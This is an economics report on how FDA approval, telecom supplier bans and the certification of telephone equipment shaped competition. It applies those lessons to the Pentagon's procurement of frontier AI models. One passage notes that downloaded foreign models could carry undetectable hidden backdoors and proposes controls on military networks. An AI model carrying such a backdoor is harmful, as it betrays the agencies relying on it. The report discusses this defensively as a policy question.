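The safety of a medicine is also hard to judge from experience, because a doctor who treats a few patients successfully learns little about rare side effects. Governments therefore require evidence from the seller before a drug goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done so since 1938. At first a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the agency had no more than 180 days to object.

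Congress made approval much harder to get with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value, but his reforms would probably have failed without thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, though some doctors had received it for experiments. Since 1962 a company has had to prove that its drug is effective as well as safe. The amendments also abolished the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over how companies test new drugs on people.

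### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Peltzman (1973) showed in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that far fewer new drugs reached the market after the 1962 Drug Amendments. The first row of figures counts drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Most of the drugs in the second row are combinations of existing drugs.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
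|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New formulas | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

To find out how much of this was due to the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new formulas depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of formulas already available. His equation predicted about 41 new formulas a year after 1962 if the law had stayed the same. The actual number was about 25 lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments. He also estimated that patients lost more from the absence of useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

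One objection is that the prediction relies on only 15 years of data. The number of new formulas peaked at 63 in 1959 and had already fallen to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that earlier fall, but someone who distrusts the equation could measure the decline from 27, which would make it 40 percent instead of 61.

Other changes around 1962 may also have contributed to the fall in new drugs. Chemists could have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made drug companies more cautious whatever the law. But a shortage of discoveries should have affected Britain too. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The amendments therefore probably caused much of the fall, though perhaps not all of it.

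Peltzman's estimate of the harm to patients is less certain. Congress wanted to keep out new drugs that did not work, so the harm depends on how much the missing drugs would have been worth. Peltzman inferred their value from demand and reached the same conclusion using experts' ratings. But he left safety to a separate study, and preventing one disaster on the scale of thalidomide could change the balance of harm and benefit.

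### Which firms lost

In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) tested whether a fall in the number of drugs hurt all companies equally, using Britain to estimate what would have happened without the FDA's rules. For example, if research productivity fell by 60 percent at small American firms and by 20 percent in Britain, this method would attribute only the additional decline to the FDA.

Thomas found that the rules had a "devastating" effect on research productivity at smaller American firms. Productivity at the largest firms fell only moderately, and these firms apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales. This is much like the outcome in Hviid and Olczak's model, where a costly rule is profitable for the firm that survives it, except that the large drug companies could have gained without lobbying for the rules.

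Britain is an imperfect comparison because it introduced its own safety reviews in the 1960s. Peltzman also pointed out that most new British drugs came from companies with substantial American sales, and these companies might abandon a drug if FDA approval cost too much. Both problems would make the effect of the FDA's rules look smaller than it was. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms as regulation made it costlier and riskier.

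More recent evidence comes from medical devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of device that the FDA had deregulated with types that it had not. Deregulation led to more and better new devices, and the increase was particularly strong among small and inexperienced firms. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, deregulation can also lower prices and improve safety. However, the FDA presumably deregulated devices that it already thought were fairly safe, so deregulation might do more harm elsewhere.

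### Is it better to be first?

Approval can also help or hurt a company depending on when it enters the market. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, explains why an impartial regulator might approve the first drug for a disease faster than later ones. Approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation and is hard to undo, so the regulator has reason to wait for more evidence. But if a disease has no treatment, patients will press for an early decision. Once nine treatments are on sale, patients will press less for a tenth, even if it is better.

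Companies that the regulator already knows have a separate advantage. In Carpenter's model, evidence of harm accumulates during the review as

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where X(t) is the harm observed after t months, μ is the product's true rate of harm, and σz(t) is random variation that makes μ hard to see. The best estimate of μ from these data alone is X(t)/t, which has a typical error of σ/√t, so it takes four times as long to halve the error. Knowledge of the company's earlier products is like having some of those months in hand. If the regulator wanted the equivalent of 24 months of evidence and a company's history was worth six, that company would wait 18 months while an unknown one waited 24. (The regulator in the full model has no fixed target and keeps weighing the benefit of approval against the value of waiting.) Carpenter shows that the advantage can persist even if the familiar company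 has a worse safety record than average.

Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, used 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 to test the prediction that early entrants are approved faster. Later entrants did wait longer, by 3.6 months for each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry. The pattern depended much more on the disease than on the company, which suggests that it resulted from patients' demands rather than drug makers' influence over the FDA.

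Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, repeated the analysis on 693 drugs and found that approval took about 2 percent longer for each successive drug for the same disease. Approval of the first drug took 19.3 months on average, so at that rate the tenth would take almost four months longer.

For medical devices, Stern found the opposite. Among 847 high-risk devices, a category that includes pacemakers and artificial heart valves, the first device of a new type took 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer to approve than the second. Only the first device faced this delay. Stern estimates that it cost the maker at least $6.7 million in returns on its capital, about 7 percent of the typical cost of bringing such a device to market.

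Stern thinks the first device in a new category waited longer for approval than later ones because neither the FDA nor the company knew what an application should contain. Unfamiliar technology does not seem to have been the reason. The FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and it understood the technology well by the time it created new categories for modified designs in the late 1990s. The first device in each of those categories still waited longer. After the agency published written guidance for nine types of device, later approvals took about 40 percent less time, a saving of 6.1 months.

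This can discourage companies that cannot afford the wait. Among makers of heart devices, financially constrained firms made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of pioneers than of followers. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same pattern for small firms. But pioneers also gain from going first, since the first device of its type has the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years.

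### Which pattern AI security review would follow

The answer probably depends on what officials are reviewing. The criteria for a facility clearance are old and written down, so the first AI company to apply should not have had to work them out for later applicants. The drug pattern is more plausible for these clearances. A military office with no language model may push harder to get its first supplier cleared than its fourth.

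Reviews of the models themselves look more like reviews of devices. There is little agreement about what evidence would prove that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, is safe to run on a classified network. The first developer to seek approval for one would have to help officials decide what to require, and its rivals could then submit the same kind of evidence. The government's vetting of frontier models before public release has a similar problem, according to a July 2026 Cato Institute commentary, which argues that nobody knows what would make a withheld model safe enough to release. The institute generally opposes such vetting, but its supporters could also want clearer standards.

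A developer might also have to be the pioneer repeatedly. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulation works partly because the product under review, a single molecule, is easy to identify. In frontier AI, it is hard to say exactly what the product is. If officials treated every new model as a new type of product, the company that released the most advanced models would face the delay each time, and a large company could withstand that more easily.

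Written guidance would help, but guidance on AI would be almost useless if it came at the FDA's pace. The agency received the first application for a drug-eluting stent, a tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine, in 2002 and did not publish guidance on these stents until 2008.

Early applicants can also get easier terms while officials are still developing the rules, as the companies in the FedRAMP 20x pilot did. The first applicant for a new kind of review may therefore gain if officials respond to uncertainty by asking for less evidence, or lose if they respond by taking longer.

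### Small inventors and large sellers

Small firms do much of the research on new drugs, which suggests that FDA approval does not favour large firms strongly enough to drive small ones out. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that companies with annual revenue below $500 million accounted for more than 70 percent of the nearly 3,000 drugs in the last phase of clinical trials. Only about 20 percent had begun development at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. But these large companies accounted for more than half of the new drugs approved since 2009, and for an even larger share of sales.

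Small firms also make up a much larger share of the first sellers of new kinds of drugs than of new kinds of devices. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, a trade-press report on Stern's research, puts their share at 36.4 to 54.5 percent for drugs and 6.9 to 17.2 percent for devices. This fits the difference in how the FDA treats pioneers, although drugs and devices differ in many other ways.

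Small drug firms survive partly because, after discovering a drug and taking it through early trials, they can license it to a large company or sell themselves to one. The large company pays for the biggest trials and has the staff to sell the drug afterwards. The FDA's rules allow this because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, the agency deals with the company that sponsors the application, which need not have discovered the drug.

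Suppose a small firm has a drug that still needs $200 million of trials, after which it has a 60 percent chance of approval. An approved drug would earn $600 million if the small firm marketed it, or $1 billion if a large company with a sales force did. The drug is now worth $160 million to the small firm (60 percent of $600 million, less the cost of the trials) and $400 million to the large one. Selling it to the large company at any price between the two leaves both better off, and if they split the gain equally, the small firm gets $280 million.

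If the FDA demanded more evidence and the trials cost $400 million, the small firm would expect to lose $40 million by going on alone. The drug would still be worth $200 million to the large company, so patients would still get it. But with no profitable alternative to selling, the small firm would get only $100 million from an equal split. Approval costs can therefore leave invention open to small firms while concentrating sales in large ones and lowering the reward for inventing. The reward falls less if several large companies bid against one another.

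The start-up in Virginia could make a similar deal by supplying its software to a contractor that already has clearances and secure networks, but its bargaining position would probably be worse than a biotechnology company's. A drug patent lets an inventor show its discovery to several buyers with less fear that one will copy it, while a contractor that sees how a useful AI tool works may be able to build its own. An approved drug also keeps its approval if another company takes over selling it. The start-up cannot take the contractor's facility clearance to a different contractor, so it may lose its access to secret work if the partnership ends.

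This arrangement suits application firms better than frontier developers. A drug company can pay for the last and most expensive stage of development, but a frontier developer must spend billions of dollars on training before it has a model to offer a contractor.

### Fees and markets with few sellers

In fiscal 2026, the FDA charged drug companies about $4.7 million to review an application with clinical data. A company with fewer than 500 employees, counting its affiliates' staff, can usually get the fee waived for its first application. The waiver helps, but according to Carpenter and Ezell, the main expense of this kind of regulation is the testing done before the regulator decides. A facility clearance has no fee, so a waiver would not help an AI company seeking one.

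Fees and delays matter more for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. A generic maker does not have to repeat the original trials, so its approval costs are much lower. But some old drugs have so few patients that even a modest cost can keep rivals out. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals raised the price of Daraprim, a decades-old treatment for a parasitic infection, from $13.50 to $750 a tablet. No other company had approval to sell it in the United States. Turing also restricted distribution, which made it hard for rivals to get samples for testing, and the FDA did not approve a generic version until 2020. An AI start-up that needs sponsorship from a rival contractor similarly depends on an incumbent.

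The free-entry model from the earlier sections shows why approval fees harm competition more in small markets. Suppose each firm's fixed cost is $1 million and approval fees add $300,000. If the market size, S, is $900 million, the number of firms falls from 29 to 25, which buyers would barely notice. If S is $9 million, the number falls from two to one and the price rises by half.

When Congress renewed the generic-drug fees in 2017, it lowered them for small companies. Those with five or fewer approved generics now pay a tenth of the largest companies' annual fee, and a newcomer pays no annual fee until it has an approved product. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that entry rose significantly and consumer prices fell after the easing of barriers associated with the 2017 law. He estimates that cheaper generics discourage some research into new drugs but that consumers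 still gain overall. The FDA was also trying to speed up generic approvals in other ways at the time, so the lower fees may explain only part of these changes.

For AI, this suggests basing help on the number of suppliers in a market as well as the size of the applicant. A tool for translating intercepted messages in a rare language may have only one or two buyers in government. Paying a second supplier's compliance costs in that market could do more for competition than a general discount for small firms.

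Fees can even help newcomers if the money pays for faster reviews. An engineer on $500,000 a year costs an employer about $41,000 for every 30 days spent waiting for a clearance. If a fee of $10,000 per applicant paid for enough investigators to shorten the wait by 30 days, the employer would be about $31,000 better off. A start-up might gain more than a large contractor, which can put the engineer on other work in the meantime.

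## Telecommunications: what happens when suppliers are excluded or certified?

Lower fees and faster reviews do not help a supplier that the government has barred by name. Telecommunications regulators have tried both exclusion and certification. Since 2018, the United States and several of its allies have been removing equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from their mobile networks. By contrast, in the 1960s and 1970s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, accept other companies' telephones once they had passed a technical test.

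### The American ban on Huawei and ZTE

Huawei and ZTE make equipment for the radio access network, which consists of the antennas, radios and computers that connect phones to an operator's main network. American officials fear that the Chinese government could order the companies to spy through this equipment or shut it down. Congress barred federal agencies from buying it in a 2018 defence law. From August 2020, the law also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment as an important part of their systems, even for private work. Hegseth claimed a similar power over contractors' private business when he acted against Anthropic, but he had no such law behind him.

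The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 then required the FCC to keep a public list of equipment that threatens national security. Huawei's equipment has been on this Covered List since March 2021 (FCC, 2026). In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new models from either company. In June 2026 it moved to ban imports of older models it had already approved, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

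The list originally covered products from named Chinese and Russian companies. The law firm Pillsbury describes a recent shift towards whole categories of foreign goods, including routers, power inverters and advanced robots. A manufacturer can now be excluded because of where it builds a product, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the company.

Many small rural carriers had bought Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap, so Congress agreed to pay for replacing it. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that the agency approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion. The FCC borrowed the other $3.08 billion in March 2025. It repaid the loan in 2026 with proceeds from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury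 after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace* (2026).

By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion, about 30 percent of the estimated cost. Carriers had certified the work as finished for 53 of 126 applications, although most had faced a deadline of May 8. About 35 percent of those still reporting had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share of six months earlier. They complained of long delivery times, higher prices and competition for supplies. Having fewer suppliers may have contributed to the shortages, but so many carriers ordering equipment to meet the same deadline would probably have caused them anyway.

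The Pentagon, by its own account, replaced Claude in most of its classified work much faster than carriers have replaced excluded suppliers' equipment. Replacing a model does not require work on cell towers. If AI stays this easy to replace, the main harm from excluding a developer will be the loss of its future models and the competition it provides, not the cost of removing its current ones.

### Removal in Britain and the European Union

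Britain inspected Huawei's equipment for ten years before excluding the company from its 5G networks. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff, supervised by British intelligence, examined its equipment for security flaws. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks, mainly because Huawei's software engineering was poor. In 2020 American sanctions cut Huawei off from many of its usual chips, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its future products. The government told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

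The European Union left the decision to its member states, which chose different rules. Realtid's *Europas telekomchefer varnar*, a Swedish report, says that Sweden barred both companies from its 5G networks, while France is letting permits for Huawei equipment expire. Germany's large operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to phase out the rest by 2029.

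In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a common rule that would identify countries posing a cybersecurity risk and give mobile operators 36 months to remove key components made by high-risk suppliers from those countries. A Huawei spokesperson objected that the rule would judge suppliers by "country of origin, rather than factual evidence and technical standards", according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026). High-risk suppliers could not regain access through certification, because the proposal would also bar official testing bodies from certifying their products, as TechInformed reports.

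EU governments have since weakened the plan. Their September draft replaced the 36-month deadline with a period that depends on the risk, the age of the equipment and the available alternatives, according to CNA's *European telcos may get more time to phase out high-risk suppliers*. In December they reportedly abandoned the plan to name countries because they feared Chinese retaliation, but kept the power to exclude individual companies (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). The law still needs agreement with the European Parliament.

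### Supplier shares before and after

The bans did not shrink Huawei worldwide. It had about 28 percent of the market for mobile network equipment in 2017, according to the research firm IHS Markit. *Market Landscape* (Pascal 2025), a report from the research firm Omdia, put its share of the market for radio access equipment at 34.2 percent in 2024. The two firms may define the market differently, but the figures show no collapse. Huawei lost sales in countries with bans and gained them in China and in emerging markets.

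The table gives Omdia's 2024 shares and two sets of European Union figures from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association. *Konec Huawei v Evropě má temnou stranu*, in the Czech business daily e15, reported the European shares. The last column is a projection, because most of the equipment is still in place. The first two index values are calculated from the shares.

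| Supplier | World, 2024 | World outside China, 2024 | EU, current | EU after a full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 34.2% | 20.9% | 25% | 0% |
| Ericsson | 25.7% | 36.0% | 40% | 58.8% |
| Nokia | 17.6% | 24.7% | 25% | 36.8% |
| ZTE | 11.4% | 2.9% | 7% | 0% |
| All others | 11.1% | 15.5% | 3% | 4.4% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | About 2,300 | About 2,400 | 2,901 | 4,816 |

The projection assumes that the remaining suppliers divide Huawei's and ZTE's 32 percent in proportion to their current sales. Ericsson's share rises from 40 percent to 58.8 percent (40/0.68), and Nokia's rises from 25 percent to 36.8 percent. The index rises by 1,915 points, and an already highly concentrated market becomes close to a duopoly.

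If a single newcomer took half of the vacated 32 percent and the existing suppliers divided the rest, Ericsson would have 49.4 percent, Nokia 30.9 percent and the newcomer 16 percent. The index would then be about 3,650, undoing more than half of the increase.

Worldwide, the index reached a ten-year high in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro published on the IEEE ComSoc technology blog (2026). The bans alone do not explain this, because Huawei was among the companies that gained share that year. In North America, the three largest suppliers in 2025 were Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026). Huawei had never sold much to the large American carriers, so its formal exclusion can explain little of the concentration there.

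### Estimates of cost, price and delay

Nearly every estimate of the bans' cost comes from an interested party. The Commission, which wants the European ban, expected operators to spend €3 billion to €4 billion a year for three years. A GSMA Intelligence study put the total at €30 billion to €40 billion. Seven operator groups, including Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, commissioned the study and supplied its data, according to *Vyřazení čínské techniky ze sítí vyjde na 35 miliard eur, tvrdí studie* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

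*EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026) emphasized that the operators' cost estimate was about three times the official one. Much of this gap arises because the Commission counted only mobile networks. GSMA Intelligence estimated €16 billion to €22 billion for mobile networks, €9 billion to €12 billion for the links that carry traffic between sites, and about €5 billion for fixed networks. For mobile networks alone, the operators' midpoint is about 65 percent above the Commission's.

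The operators' figure is also a gross cost. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the think tank ECIPE, objects that operators would have replaced some of the equipment anyway. If an operator removes a radio two years before the end of its ten-year life, the ban brings forward a purchase and wastes perhaps a fifth of the old radio's value, not the full price of a new one. But the Commission's estimate did not use operators' data, and the European Parliament's researchers found several gaps in the analysis behind the proposal, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*.

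Iain Morris, an editor at the trade publication Light Reading, considers the trade association a poor source because Huawei provides much of its funding, partly by exhibiting at its annual congress. He adds that this does not make the report wrong. Huawei says it had no part in the study, according to *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa*, an article on the Norwegian site Digi.no.

GSMA Intelligence expects mobile equipment to cost 24 percent more after a full ban, or 43 percent more if the largest remaining supplier takes all of the banned suppliers' sales. It treats these figures as indicative, because they come from a standard formula for initial merger screening, which assumes that no new suppliers enter and that buyers do not change their behaviour. Carril and Duggan found no clear rise in weapons prices after the defence mergers, so more concentration need not mean much higher prices.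 But a mobile operator has less power over Ericsson than the Pentagon has over a contractor that sells mainly to it.

Earlier forecasts of delay and cost were just as partisan. The mobile trade association said in 2019 that a European ban would cost €55 billion and delay 5G by 18 months. In a study funded by Huawei, Oxford Economics predicted that excluding a major supplier would raise the cost of 5G investment by 8 to 29 percent, depending on the country. The British government, which had less reason to exaggerate, estimated that its restrictions would cause a total delay of two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

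Strand Consult, a Danish firm that sells research on the industry, says many operators switched suppliers during their 5G upgrade without paying more or delaying the rollout. Two of Denmark's three 4G networks used Huawei equipment, and both operators changed supplier when they upgraded. Strand Consult's claim is plausible for operators who were about to replace their equipment anyway, but less so for those who had just installed Chinese 5G radios. No independent study seems to have compared otherwise similar countries with and without bans, so the effect on price and rollout speed is uncertain.

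### Open RAN: paying for new suppliers

Governments hoped to replace Huawei with more than two suppliers. An operator traditionally buys its radios and the computers that control them from one manufacturer, because one maker's parts do not work well with another's. Open RAN replaces each maker's private connections between radios and computers with published interfaces, so an operator could buy radios from one company and software from another. A newcomer could enter the market with a single part instead of a whole network.

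Britain announced £250 million in 2020 to diversify its suppliers. In 2022 the US Congress created a $1.5 billion fund for open networks, to be spent over ten years. Its first round of grants came to about $140 million, including $50 million for a testing centre run by the satellite and wireless company Dish. The second round offered up to $420 million for developing open radios. These figures are awards and budgets, and there seems to be no reliable public total of what governments have spent.

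Some companies did enter or expand. Mavenir, an American software company, won contracts in several countries, as did the Japanese manufacturers NEC and Fujitsu. Samsung, already a large supplier elsewhere, became a supplier to Vodafone's British network. Dish built a new national network around Open RAN but struggled to attract customers. In 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and move Dish's customers onto AT&T's network.

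Their market share remains small, with NEC at 0.9 percent of worldwide revenue in 2024 and Fujitsu at 0.5 percent, Pascal reports. The combined share of all suppliers outside the top five rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 6.4 percent in 2024, largely because the Indian company Tejas Networks equipped BSNL, a carrier owned by the Indian government. As with early computer chips, a large order helped a newcomer more than research money did. But the top five were back at about 95 percent in 2025, and Dell'Oro puts their share at 97 percent for the third quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

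The largest Open RAN contract went to an incumbent. In December 2023, AT&T agreed to pay Ericsson up to about $14 billion over five years for a network with open interfaces, which includes replacing Nokia's equipment. By the first half of 2025, Ericsson apparently had more than 60 percent of the North American market, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro Group* (2025). That share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration above 3,600.

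An operator that buys from several suppliers has to make their equipment work together, and the suppliers can blame each other if calls drop. Buying everything from Ericsson avoids both problems, even if the interfaces are open. Stefan Pongratz of Dell'Oro expects open interfaces to become common but thinks networks that mix suppliers are unlikely to play a major role, according to Fierce Network's *Dell'Oro*. Open interfaces may still restrain prices, because Ericsson knows that AT&T could later switch part of its network to another supplier.

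### How AT&T lost control of the telephone

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T forbade its customers to connect other suppliers' equipment to its network. It argued that a faulty device could injure its workers or disrupt other people's calls. Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, sold a device called the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on a telephone. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to the network. AT&T told customers not to use it, and Carter sued.

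In 1968 the FCC ruled that the ban was unreasonable. Customers could attach their own devices as long as these did not harm the network, and AT&T could set reasonable technical standards. AT&T responded by requiring customers to connect other companies' equipment through a protective device, which it supplied for a monthly charge. Customers who rented AT&T's own telephones did not need the device.

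Suppose AT&T rented out a small office switchboard for $200 a month, and a rival could profitably offer one just as good for $180. If customers who chose the rival's switchboard had to pay AT&T $5 a month for a protective device on each of ten lines, their total would be $230. The rival would have to cut its price below $150 to win the sale. This is a barrier to entry even by Stigler's definition, because only the newcomer's customers pay the fee. It also resembles the strategy that Salop and Scheffman describe.

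The concern about safety had some basis. In 1970, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, but that certifying equipment could prevent this harm as well as AT&T's devices could. The FCC adopted a certification programme in 1975. AT&T and state regulators challenged it in court and lost, and by the end of the decade it applied to nearly all telephone equipment.

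The new rules, known as Part 68, defined four kinds of harm: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the network's equipment, faulty billing, and worse service for other people. A manufacturer tested its product against published limits and registered it with the FCC. The customer could then plug it into a standard jack without asking AT&T. The rules did not require a telephone to sound good, because a bad one harmed mainly its buyer.

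Many companies entered the market. ROLM, a Californian maker of rugged military computers, started selling computerized office switchboards in 1975, and with the Canadian companies Northern Telecom and Mitel it took much of the switchboard market from AT&T. Other manufacturers sold cheap telephones, answering machines and modems that plugged directly into a phone jack. Registration was not the only cause, since cheap electronics were also making new products possible. But those products could not have spread so easily if each had needed a device rented from AT&T.

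### What separates exclusion from certification, and what it means for AI

An American AI developer poses a different risk from Huawei. The worry about Huawei is that the Chinese government could one day force it to sabotage a network, perhaps through a routine software update. No laboratory can test for that, and even the inspectors at Huawei's British centre could not vouch for later versions of its software. By contrast, the Pentagon can take an American developer to court, inspect its offices and prosecute its staff.

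The legal basis for exclusion also matters. Huawei's exclusion rests partly on laws Congress wrote for that purpose, while an official designated Anthropic under broader powers. For an American developer, a technical standard can address many of the questions officials raise. The government could require that the developer be unable to change or switch off a model once it is on a military network, that the model send nothing outside that network, and that officials test each new version before using it. According to Judge Lin's findings, Claude already met most of these conditions.

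Some Chinese AI developers differ from Huawei in that an agency could download their models and run them on its own isolated computers, where the developer could neither update the model nor receive the agency's data. The model could still contain a hidden backdoor, and nobody has a dependable test for one. A ban may therefore be reasonable for sensitive work but excessive for translating public documents.

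Excluding a supplier does more harm when fewer good suppliers remain. A full European ban would leave two large makers of mobile equipment, so a problem at either would affect much of the continent. In a market with four equal AI suppliers, excluding one raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration from 2,500 to 3,333, and excluding another raises it to 5,000. The second exclusion increases concentration twice as much as the first, so a government should need stronger evidence for it.

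A published standard helps new firms most when it covers a few harms that a laboratory can measure, as the telephone rules did. Open RAN's interfaces are also public, but meeting them does not prove that the assembled network will perform well. In AI, checking that a model sends no data off a network is a fairly narrow task, like testing a telephone. Showing that an agent will behave well among hundreds of other military programs is much more like building a mobile network from several companies' parts, so buyers may again prefer one large supplier.

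The standard also does little to help newcomers if a competitor controls it. AT&T's protective device had a real purpose, but AT&T owned it, set its price and exempted its own telephones. A cloud company that sells its own AI models is in a similar position when a smaller developer needs its classified network. The remedy used for telephones would work fairly well here too. A government agency could publish the tests and connection fees, and require the cloud company to put its own models through the same tests and pay the same fees for them.

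## Has the government market for frontier AI widened or narrowed?

The US military can choose from more AI models than it could in 2024, but the increase is smaller than its announcements suggest. The announcements include signed agreements as well as working models, and companies that mainly supply the computers that run other firms' models.

### Agreements and working models

Microsoft put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret network in May 2024. It was already answering questions, but intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). Claude became available for secret data that November through a Palantir system (Axios, 2024, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*). The Pentagon's AI office announced its awards to four developers in July 2025 (CDAO, 2025), but an award alone did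 not put a model on any network.

| Date | Network | Models or companies | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Top-secret intelligence cloud | GPT-4, through Microsoft | Running, awaiting accreditation |
| November 2024 | IL6 (secret) | Claude, through Palantir | Available to users |
| July 2025 | No particular network | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Awards for future work |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, IL5 (sensitive but unclassified) | Gemini | In use |
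| May 2026 | IL6 and IL7 | Eight companies | Agreements, some unfinished |
| August 2026 | GenAI.mil, IL5 | ChatGPT and Grok | In use |
| September 2026 | Classified systems, including Maven | ChatGPT and Grok | In use |

The May 2026 agreements are the hardest to interpret. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the eight companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at both classified levels. Breaking Defense reported that their AI had been approved for those networks. But in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorization, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions.

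Five of the eight companies signed mainly to supply models. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX make leading proprietary ones, Reflection was working on an open one, and NVIDIA's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also build models, but they mainly provide secure computing.

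Vincent reported that in September Emil Michael named only ChatGPT and Grok when describing what Maven's users had instead of Claude. He did not give a full list, so other models may be in use. But if he was right that the Pentagon had relied on one model before, the public record shows an increase from one to two, rather than to eight, in regular classified work.

The unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, also widened slowly. Gemini was the only leading commercial model on it from December 2025 until ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had said at the launch that other models would soon follow. OpenAI signed its agreement in 2025 (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*), so it waited at least eight months. In June 2026, it still expected to join the platform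 in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). No reason for the delay seems to be public, but OpenAI almost certainly had the money to comply.

Google therefore had almost nine months without a direct competitor on a platform that gained 1.7 million users, more than half of the department's staff, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The lack of a competitor may not matter much for ordinary chat. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that having several models lets users compare their answers, accuracy and speed.

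Tools that people have built with Gemini would be harder to move. By May the department counted hundreds of thousands of "agents" on the platform. Most were presumably simple, since one official complained in September that it was impossible to build agents there.

### Reflection, a supplier without a product

Reflection is a useful test of the claim that only established companies can qualify for classified work. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in March 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). It had not released a model when it signed its Pentagon agreement in May 2026. It announced Beam on October 5 and had published the weights by October 16, when Deutscher (2026) reported their release in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*.

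Reflection won its place as a two-year-old company with no product, which disproves the strongest version of the claim, that a company needs a long record of successful models. But the Pentagon agreed to use something that did not yet exist, so the agreement is little evidence that Reflection can get a model through a classified review. There seems to be no public report of Beam running on a classified network.

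Reflection also had far more money than most start-ups. In the summer of 2026 it agreed to buy $6.3 billion of computing capacity from SpaceX and $1 billion from the cloud company Nebius. The two deals total 146 times the $50 million of compliance costs in the sceptics' example. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Reflection got in because it could afford to train a model, which the start-up in Virginia could not do on anything like this scale. Reflection also relies for much of its computing on SpaceX, which sells Grok to the same customer.

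Even with these resources, Reflection is some way behind the frontier. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had already replaced in August. Beam may appeal to the Pentagon because it is American and open, since the leading open models are Chinese.

Forlini considers Thinking Machines Lab the Western company most comparable to Reflection. It released its first model in July, three months before Reflection, but was not among the eight. Reflection's success is therefore a poor guide to how other young companies will fare. Thinking Machines may never have applied, however, so its absence does not prove that officials favoured Reflection.

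### Entering through another company's systems

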